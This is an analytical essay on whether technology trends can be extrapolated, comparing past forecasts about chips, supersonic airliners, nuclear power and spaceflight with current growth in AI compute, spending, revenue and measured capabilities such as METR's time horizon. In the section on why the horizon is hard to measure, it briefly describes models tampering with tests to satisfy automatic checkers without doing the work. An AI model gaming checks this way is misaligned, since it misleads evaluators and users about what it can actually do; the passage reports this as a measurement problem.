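The engineers who expected 20-gigahertz processors had decades of data and still misjudged which trend would last. The five structural features may be no better a guide, because people chose them after they knew that chips had succeeded and that supersonic airliners and cheap reactors had not.

### Explanations chosen after the fact

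Many technologies were improving quickly around 1970. Suppose there were fifty, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of keeping up its pace for forty years, for reasons nobody could have foreseen. On average five would have done so, and the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Historians would then have studied the technologies that kept improving and found reasons for their success.

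With so few cases, it is easy to find apparent reasons why some extrapolations succeeded and others failed. If a coin toss decided whether each of one success and three failures had a certain trait, the chance that only the success had it would be 1 in 16. A historian who considered twenty such traits would have a better than 70 per cent chance of finding at least one that only the success had.

The history of printing circuits is a real example. Chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, gives the width of the finest line they can print as

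k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on things such as the lens and the chemical. In 1977 engineers took k to be about 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 240 nanometres. This gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light. If that had happened, historians could have used the formula to show that it was inevitable. Instead, lens makers built much larger lenses, k fell to 0.8 in factories, and users learned to work with a smaller margin for focusing errors. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres. Henderson warns that explanations based on a technology's inner logic have a "seductive clarity" after the event.

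The reply to the objection has to come from what people could read at the time.

### What was in print about chips

Someone who looked up the physical limits of chips in 1970 would have found discouraging estimates. Wallmark and Marcus calculated an "absolute lower limit" on device size in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), based on random variations in impurity atoms, manufacturing precision, heat and cosmic rays. For a computer of 100,000 components meant to run for a month between failures, the smallest practical device was a cube about 10 micrometres on a side. The working parts of many devices at the time were already within two to five times that size. A chart for hobbyists in Electronics World's *Microelectronics* (1963) gave the limit as 10¹³ devices per cubic foot, or one for every cube about 14 micrometres on a side.

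Ten years later, physicists were more optimistic. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) calculated how short a transistor could be before its insulating layer broke down or current leaked straight through the channel. They concluded that transistors could be a tenth as long as the smallest of the day, and that a chip could hold about a thousand times as many. At one doubling a year, chips would reach that limit within a decade.

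Hoeneisen and Mead said they had considered only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide. Engineers later changed both the shape and the insulator. Hoeneisen and Mead could envisage at most about 100 million transistors per square centimetre, and Nvidia's H100 has roughly a hundred times that density. But they put the lowest practical supply voltage for the smallest transistors at 0.7 volts, close to what leading chips use today.

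The industry's leaders disagreed as well. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore recalls three early forecasts. One implied that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together they implied that 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000, would supply the whole market. Moore and his colleagues thought 250,000 gates per wafer was ridiculous, but wafers passed that number long ago.

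A well-informed reader in the early 1970s had good reason to expect about ten more years of fast progress in chips but hardly any reason to expect fifty.

### Sixty years of predicted endings

Experts have kept predicting limits ever since. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* cites a 1995 analysis by the engineer James Meindl that put the minimum channel length of a conventional transistor at about 100 nanometres. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* reports that in its 1999 roadmap the industry warned of a "Red Brick Wall" at the 100-nanometre generation.

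| Year | Limit named | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Devices about 10 micrometres across (Wallmark and Marcus) | Memory cells were smaller by the mid-1980s |
| 1972 | Channels of about 0.15 micrometres, with chips reaching the limit within a decade (Hoeneisen and Mead) | Channels reached this length around 2000 |
| 1977 | Lines of 1.44 micrometres, printed with light | Lines were well under 1 micrometre by 1994 |
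| 1994 | Lines of 0.2 micrometres, printed with light | Lines were about 0.04 micrometres by around 2010 |
| 1995 | Channels of 0.1 micrometres (Meindl) | Channels were about half as long by 2004 |
| 1999 | The 100-nanometre generation, by 2005 (by 2003 in the 2001 roadmap) | 90-nanometre chips were on sale by 2004 |

*Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* adds a more recent claimed barrier, at 10 nanometres, and concludes that all such claims had so far proved wrong. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst who made his living from the chip industry, defended Moore's law in Scientific American in 1996 and 2004. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he puts his record on the subject, by his own count, at 38 to 0.

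Some of the warnings were right about things other than size. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) predicted that processors' power use would rise sharply below the 100-nanometre generation. Clock speeds stopped rising within about two years, so the roadmap's limit was roughly right for speed, though not for size. In 1996 Hutcheson wrote that a permanent rise in the cost per bit would probably change the industry's business models. Two decades later he could still say that no such rise had happened, but memory prices have since risen steeply.

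Most of the failed predictions described the limits of one design and assumed that engineers would keep to it. A forecaster could have avoided this mistake by measuring the room for improvement against the laws of physics, but the same test would have made crewed spaceflight look as promising as chips, because those laws also allow very fast travel.

### The critics of supersonic airliners

Interavia's *L'avion commercial supersonique* (1961) reported that almost nobody doubted supersonic airliners would come. Every American, British and French manufacturer believed that no technical obstacle prevented flying passengers at two or three times the speed of sound, and they were right about twice the speed of sound.

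Bo Lundberg, the director general of Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute, thought that supersonic airliners would lose money. In *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, Lundberg (1962) estimated the speed for each distance beyond which flying faster would be pointless, and found that the planned airliners came close to it. He argued that few passengers would give up a night's sleep to save a few hours, so a supersonic airliner could fly only at convenient times and would spend at most two-thirds as many hours a year in the air as an ordinary long-range jet. Heat and complexity would also make it more expensive to maintain. Eight years before 1970, he was already making the argument from fast iteration. He expected new subsonic types to appear about 15 times as often as new supersonic ones, so the gap in running costs would keep widening.

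People remember Lundberg because he was right about Concorde, but he also expected tremendous markets for aircraft that could take off vertically or from short runways, and those markets never appeared.

He was not the only one to see the problems, though. Time's *Never Before* quoted his warning that a 180-ton supersonic airliner would wake sleepers in a band about 70 miles wide. According to *Advice and Dissent*, US government studies and congressional hearings had covered the sonic boom and engine noise between 1960 and 1963. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would build its own supersonic airliner. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* reports that Nixon's advisory panel generally thought the project economically and environmentally unsound. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971.

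### Warnings about reactors and rockets

The best warning about nuclear power came from inside the industry. In 1953 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wrote that a reactor on paper is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, while a real one is large, complicated, expensive and late. A congressional committee printed his memo in 1970. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American utilities, called the rush of reactor orders in 1966 and 1967 a bandwagon. The utilities' own rising cost estimates were another warning.

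Astronauts first landed on the Moon in July 1969, and that September a group advising Nixon described how a crew could reach Mars in the 1980s. But NASA's budget had been falling since 1966, and in 1970 the agency cancelled three Moon landings. Lundberg had already written that he did not expect significant numbers of paying passengers in outer space within a hundred years.

### Scoring the candidates

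The table below scores five technologies on the structural features, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), using evidence available by about 1975. The fifth, magnetic bubble memory, was then still a promising rival to disks.

| | Chips | Airliner speed | Nuclear power | Crewed spaceflight | Bubble memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical headroom | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Scale-down benefit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
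| Modular design with fast iteration | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elastic demand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sustained investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Nuclear power gets only 1 for headroom because its advantage was in the fuel, and the power industry already knew that fuel was a small part of the cost. Chips get only 1 each for demand and investment because military and space programmes had bought most of the early ones, and those budgets were shrinking.

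Several scores are open to dispute. A reader who trusted the limit of 1962 would have given chips 0 for headroom, putting them behind bubble memory. A nuclear enthusiast could have given reactors 2 for headroom, 2 for demand because electricity use was growing fast, and 1 for modular design because manufacturers were promising standard plants, raising nuclear power's total to 7. Anyone filling in the table today also knows the outcome, which probably influences the scores.

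Chips differed from aircraft, reactors and rockets mainly because they improved as they got smaller and because new versions could be built and tested quickly. Physical headroom and investment distinguish chips much less, since rockets also had the headroom and reactors also had the investment. A careful forecaster would probably have ranked chips at or near the top of the technologies whose extrapolations could be trusted, but could not have confidently distinguished them from bubble memory.

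### Cases that break the pattern

Bubble memory had most of the features and failed. So did electron-beam printing, at least as a way of mass-producing chips. The engineer Fabian Pease notes that researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature in 1963, when factories were making features a thousand times larger. Several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron beams and X-rays in the 1970s and 1980s, but neither displaced printing with light. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than the established one.

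Both lost to rivals that were also small electronic or optical technologies with room to improve. A defender of the features can therefore fairly say that the forecast "small electronic devices will keep improving" was correct and only the choice of device was wrong. But this makes the forecast less useful to anyone deciding what to invest in.

Other technologies lacked some of these features and still improved quickly. A magnetic resonance scanner has to be big enough to hold a patient, and it sells in small numbers at a high price. Yet in Magee's data these scanners improved faster than processor chips, perhaps because much of the gain came from better electronics and computing. Solar modules have to be large to catch sunlight, but their price still fell for decades. In 1977, printing with light seemed to have less than a factor of two of improvement left, but it later printed lines about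 36 times finer than the supposed limit. A technology can therefore improve quickly without benefiting from being made smaller, and that benefit doesn't guarantee fast improvement.

### The table against a plain trend

A correct ranking of five technologies multiplies the odds that the features matter by at most five, because the eventual winner would come first one time in five if the features had nothing to do with success, and every time if they decided it completely. The real factor is smaller because people chose the features knowing the answer. The patent data on 27 kinds of technology are better evidence, although they test only the claim about how much a design's parts interfere with each other.

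The alternative is to ignore the features and extend whichever trend has been measured for longest. In 1970 that would have favoured aircraft. In Lundberg's data, airliner speeds rose by 4 to 5 per cent a year from the mid-1920s to 1950, then jumped by 65 per cent when the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Extending the 4 to 5 per cent growth from the 707's speed gives about 1,200 to 1,400 mph in 1976, the year Concorde began carrying passengers at about 1,350 mph. The extrapolation was excellent as a forecast of what airliners could do, but it badly overestimated how fast most people would be flying.

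Transistor counts on chips kept rising, but more slowly than the trend implied. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every year would have taken the count to 4.7 million by 1982, but Intel's newest processor that year had 134,000. Licklider and Taylor's slower rate, with cost halving every two years, was based on two decades of data instead of one and proved much closer to the long-term pace.

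Trends have also continued past calculated limits. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) reported that the smallest feature on commercial chips had shrunk by about 13 per cent a year since 1958, and that at this rate it would reach 0.1 micrometres around 2000. Chips passed that size about three or four years late. In 1994, experts who calculated a limit for printing chips with light still put it at 0.2 micrometres.

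A trend supplies the number and date missing from the table, and the table gives some reason to trust one trend over another. Albright's claim that the important trends were already visible in 1967 is true of computing, but the trends in airliner speed and electricity demand were just as visible. A forecaster who used both methods in 1970 would have had good reason to back electronics over faster airliners, and to forecast about ten years at a time, as Moore did when he revised his forecast after its ten years were up.

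## Can the inputs to AI keep growing as chip density did?

Transistor density now grows slowly, but the computation used to train a leading AI model has doubled about every five months since 2020. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then train it further through practice on tasks such as programming. Running the finished model for users, called *inference*, takes additional computation.

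Developers get better models from more computation, better algorithms and more data, and all three cost money. Recent growth rates are:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation to train a leading language model, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training a leading model, since 2020 | 3.5 times |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
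| Length of a training run, since 2020 | 1.4 times |
| Training data for language models | 2.7 times |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times (range 2 to 6) |

The first four figures come from *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The figure for data comes from *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, and Epoch AI estimated the other two separately. Threefold progress in algorithms means a developer can train an equally good model a year later with a third of the computation.

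The fivefold rate is less certain for recent models, because few developers publish how much computation they use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a 2026 preprint, fitted a trend to twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026 and found computation growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. It puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, less than the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Either these estimates are rough or growth has slowed. Even at 3.5 times a year, computation doubles every six or seven months, nearly four times as fast as transistor counts did.

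### More from each chip, or more chips?

Moore's law gave buyers twice as many components every two years at roughly the same price. AI developers get a similar bargain. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, a fixed budget buys twice as much after two years. To get five times as much in one year, a developer also has to spend more:

growth in spending = 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6.

This is close to Epoch's direct estimate that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in computation, or a quarter if computing improves at the more recent rate of 1.49 times a year.

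Part of the factor of 3.6 comes from longer training runs, which use up more of the chips' working life. If runs become 1.4 times longer each year, developers must spend about 2.5 times as much each year on the chips in use at any one time.

Moore's law also required rising spending, but the cost of training a leading AI model is growing much faster. At 3.5 times a year, that cost takes a little over two years to grow by the same factor as spending on chip research did between 1971 and 2014. The comparison is inexact, since one figure is an industry's research budget and the other is the cost of a single model.

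### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who wants the best possible model on a given date must decide when to start training. An earlier start gives more computing time but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of L years achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

L × e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar. Together that is about fourfold, so r is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the trend in run lengths, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

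Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had settled at around two months. If so, the whole 3.6-fold yearly increase has to come from spending on more chips.

### Can revenue keep up?

Estimates of what a leading model costs to train vary severalfold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's models, while *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from $1.5 billion. If the cost grew 3.5 times a year from the higher figure, one run would cost about $225 billion in 2030. At 2.4 times a year, the average since 2016, it would cost about $50 billion. The scenario in *Memory Scarcity* assumes that computation grows only 2.5 times a year and projects a cost of $18 billion, or $38 billion if the memory shortage persists.

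So far, revenue has grown about as fast as training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the sales of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Extrapolated to a full year, their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

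Computation takes up much of this money. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*) and spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter, while OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

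You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They do not offer this as a forecast. Either growth will slow within that time or AI will change the economy beyond recognition.

Developers can borrow against future revenue for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Most of the lenders have a guarantee from Broadcom, which supplies the chips, or from Google. Investors in the chip loans accepted 5.75 per cent interest with Broadcom's guarantee, while those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

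This is good evidence for the next year or two but weaker evidence for 2030, because lenders are relying partly on large companies that are themselves spending heavily. Epoch AI estimated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined cash flow from operations in the third quarter of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud companies on course for $770 billion this year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Investors were just as willing to lend for optical fibre in the late 1990s.

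### Chips, electricity and text

Leading developers have been able to expand their computing power faster than chip production has grown because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five.

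After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49 times a year, annual spending would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy produces today.

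Single training runs have more room to grow. *AI in 2030* estimated in 2025 that a leading run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI chips while it lasted. If computation per run grows fivefold a year and the world's total grows 2.5-fold, a run's share doubles every year and reaches 100 per cent in a little over five years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so they would run short sooner.

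Chip supply depends on parts that have little to do with transistor size. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenario, a memory shortage cuts the yearly gain in computation per dollar from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. The actual gain has been much larger since 2023, although computation per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

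The power that leading training runs draw has been growing 2.1-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* expects the largest runs to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power stations can produce. The world has enough electricity for this, since the report's central projection is that all AI data centres will use about 1.2 per cent of global demand in 2030, but it is hard to deliver so much power to a few places quickly. Developers can reduce this problem by splitting a run among several sites, as Google has already done.

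Larger sites also take longer to build, and Epoch AI has argued that computation will therefore grow more slowly. A developer could rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site first, the doubling time will have lengthened to at least ten months.

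Text written by people could run out sooner. *AI in 2030* estimates the public stock at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and expects leading runs to have used all of it before 2030. Images, video and audio might make the stock ten times larger, but if use grows 2.7-fold a year, that would last only about two years and four months. Developers are therefore turning to text generated by models. Epoch AI cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose developers generated trillions of tokens of practice from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but nobody yet knows how far it will work in other fields.

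### Who expects growth to slow, and when?

An earlier study by Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data and signal delays between chips would allow computation to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It noted that this rate was faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (2 times a year), solar installation (1.5 times) or genome sequencing (3.3 times). *AI in 2030* argues that growth of four to five times a year is the most likely outcome, and that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computation of those of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes continued exponential growth as technically feasible until about 2030.

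These are mostly claims that growth is physically possible, and they depend on investors continuing to pay. The estimate of the developers' share of the world's chips also comes from Epoch AI, and its author concludes that the growth of computation cannot last unless the world economy changes fundamentally soon. Both positions could be right, because growth could continue for several years and then slow.

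The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computation, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that training by practice yields little improvement per extra unit of computation. Developers could increase the computation used for it tenfold at little cost while it was a small part of the total, but it is now a large part, so each further increase is expensive.

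*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how fast a developer would raise its training budget to maximise profit, and finds that actual budgets are growing faster than even its most permissive assumptions justify. The gap may be smaller than it appears, because the paper assumes that budgets grow fivefold a year, which is Epoch's rate for computation. Epoch's rate for cost is lower. Companies may also overspend deliberately to win customers from rivals, but investors will not fund that indefinitely.

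### Cheaper at every level except the top

AI resembles computing most closely in the falling price of a given ability. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Computer power, which Nordhaus found grew 55 per cent a year, took about four to five years to improve as much. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score chosen.

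Better chips lower the price by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins caused by competition account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.6 to 7. Of these three, only better algorithms and smaller models can keep lowering the price indefinitely, because sellers cannot sell at a loss for long.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and worked through longer chains of reasoning. People who replaced their personal computers in the decades of Moore's law usually paid about the same or less for the new one, whereas someone who always wants the best AI model pays more each year for the same set of tasks.

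Competition from models that are nearly as good as the best also makes training costs harder to recover. Epoch AI reports that the best models anyone can download have trailed the leading commercial ones by about four months since January 2026. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenario, the cost of matching an older leading model falls towards $5 million by 2030, while the cost of a new leading model rises to at least $18 billion. Only customers who need the best model would then pay for its development, much as Concorde depended on the few passengers willing to pay for speed.

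Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to settle how much it could make up for slower spending. Over five years, a twofold yearly improvement compounds to a 32-fold gain, and a sixfold improvement to nearly 7,800-fold. Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing computation, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *AI in 2030* reports some evidence of this.

### Headroom, scale-down benefit and investment

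The strongest argument that AI has physical room to improve is that nobody knows the minimum amount of computation a given task requires, so algorithms could still improve a great deal. For chips, *AI in 2030* counts on at least a further 50-fold improvement, but at fivefold annual growth that would last less than two and a half years. AI hardware therefore has much less room to improve than chips had in the early 1970s, and AI is using up that room much faster.

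AI benefits from scaling down, but less than chips did. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model is cheaper and faster to run, which is a major reason old abilities become cheap so quickly. However, someone has to build the large model first, whereas shrinking a transistor improved it directly. The leading models have mostly improved by becoming larger, as merchant ships did, and each generation needs more chips, memory and electricity. Like solar farms, data centres have the advantage of consisting of thousands of identical units.

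Investment is much stronger in AI than it ever was in chips, but its present growth rate is much less sustainable. If developers stopped raising their budgets altogether, the useful computation in a training run would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, compared with about 15-fold now, because chips improve 1.49-fold per dollar and algorithms improve threefold each year. Even if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, useful computation would grow about 2.2-fold, still faster than Moore's law.

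## Can AI's abilities and markets be extrapolated like computing's?

Most forecasts about AI concern what models will be able to do, which is harder to measure than chips, dollars or megawatts. Moore had an unusually good measure, because a chip with 2,000 components has exactly twice as many as one with 1,000. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like this. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) can reflect a tiny gain in ability or an enormous one. Benchmarks can usually rank two models, but they cannot show how many times better one is.

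The closest AI equivalent of Moore's measure tracks the training needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, halving it about every nine months. Such a trend can support a forecast that existing abilities will get cheaper, but it can't predict what the best model of 2030 will do.

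### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models and measures their ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability.

METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

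p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

By the figures in Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives METR's fits since 2019 and since 2023, and METR (2026) supplied the one since 2024:

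| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 188 days | 4 times | 57 times |
| 2023 | 129 days | 7 times | 360 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 5,000 times |

A model's time horizon, 12 hours in February 2026, would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2027 on the fastest trend, in autumn 2028 on the middle one and in late 2029 on the slowest. These dates span only two years, but each assumes its trend continues. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by practice uses a large share of developers' computation, much as Ord argues.

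### Why the horizon became hard to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the upper end of its estimate was uncertain, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those figures are nearly four doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the middle rate. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it could say only that Anthropic's next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

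In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

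The result also depends on how evaluators score cheating. A model can sometimes satisfy an automatic checker without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of the 4-hour tasks and 20% of the 16-hour tasks, and cheats successfully on another 30% at each length. Its horizon is 4 hours if cheating counts as failure and 16 hours, two doublings longer, if cheating counts as success.

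The shape of the curve also makes extrapolation harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This probably explains part of the horizon's early growth.

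*How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve almost guarantees a straight line on the logarithmic chart whenever a new model solves one more task. That claim is too strong, because the formula cannot make new models solve longer tasks at regular intervals. But if the result depends on a few long tasks, the line can look smoother than the actual progress.

### Epoch's index and the benchmarks that filled up

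Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and models now reach it quickly, so trends in these scores cannot support a ten-year forecast. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set in between.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid this problem. The index combines at least four scores for each model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, so new tests can replace old ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to work through long chains of reasoning. Over the same period, models without this training improved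 by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so a score of 150 is not 15 per cent better than one of 130. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule is based on the same models.

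The index is a reasonable basis for forecasting how well next year's models will do on next year's benchmarks. The horizon can support forecasts a year or two ahead for software tasks that a computer can check. Neither record is long enough for a bold extrapolation. When Licklider and Taylor wrote in 1968, computer costs had been falling for two decades, while METR's horizon series covers seven years and its steepest part covers only two.

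### Benchmarks against real work

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most paid work. Naam estimates Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 4 hours for 80 per cent success. If its 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours, the formula's b is 1, and the same curve gives 51 minutes at 95 per cent success and less than 10 minutes at 99 per cent. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person two working days may therefore be dependable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

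The tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes, as METR does, that a computer can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to measuring difficulty by human time. A job can take a person a day because it is hard or because it is long and tedious, and a fast machine has a much greater advantage in tedious work.

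OpenAI and Google have published their models' success rates on work inside their own companies. Naam calculates that the models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the ECI gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, it would be a little under two years behind, but Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly.

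He is probably right about reliable work and wrong about long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents, programs that work through a task on their own, went from 23 to 46 per cent success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. METR's formula, applied to these figures with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

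| OpenAI's own research tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| Length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimates are rough, particularly at 80 per cent, where the estimated length is far below the lengths measured. Researchers may also have given the agents different work as the models improved. Still, the estimates suggest that the benchmark is a fairly good guide to the growth in what AI can sometimes do, but not to the growth in what an employer can rely on it to do.

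Other tests of real work gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that most users disliked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra despite its scores. The model solved extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted.

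### Do buyers behave like buyers of computing?

The annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, although annualised figures are projections that depend on customers continuing to buy at the same rate.

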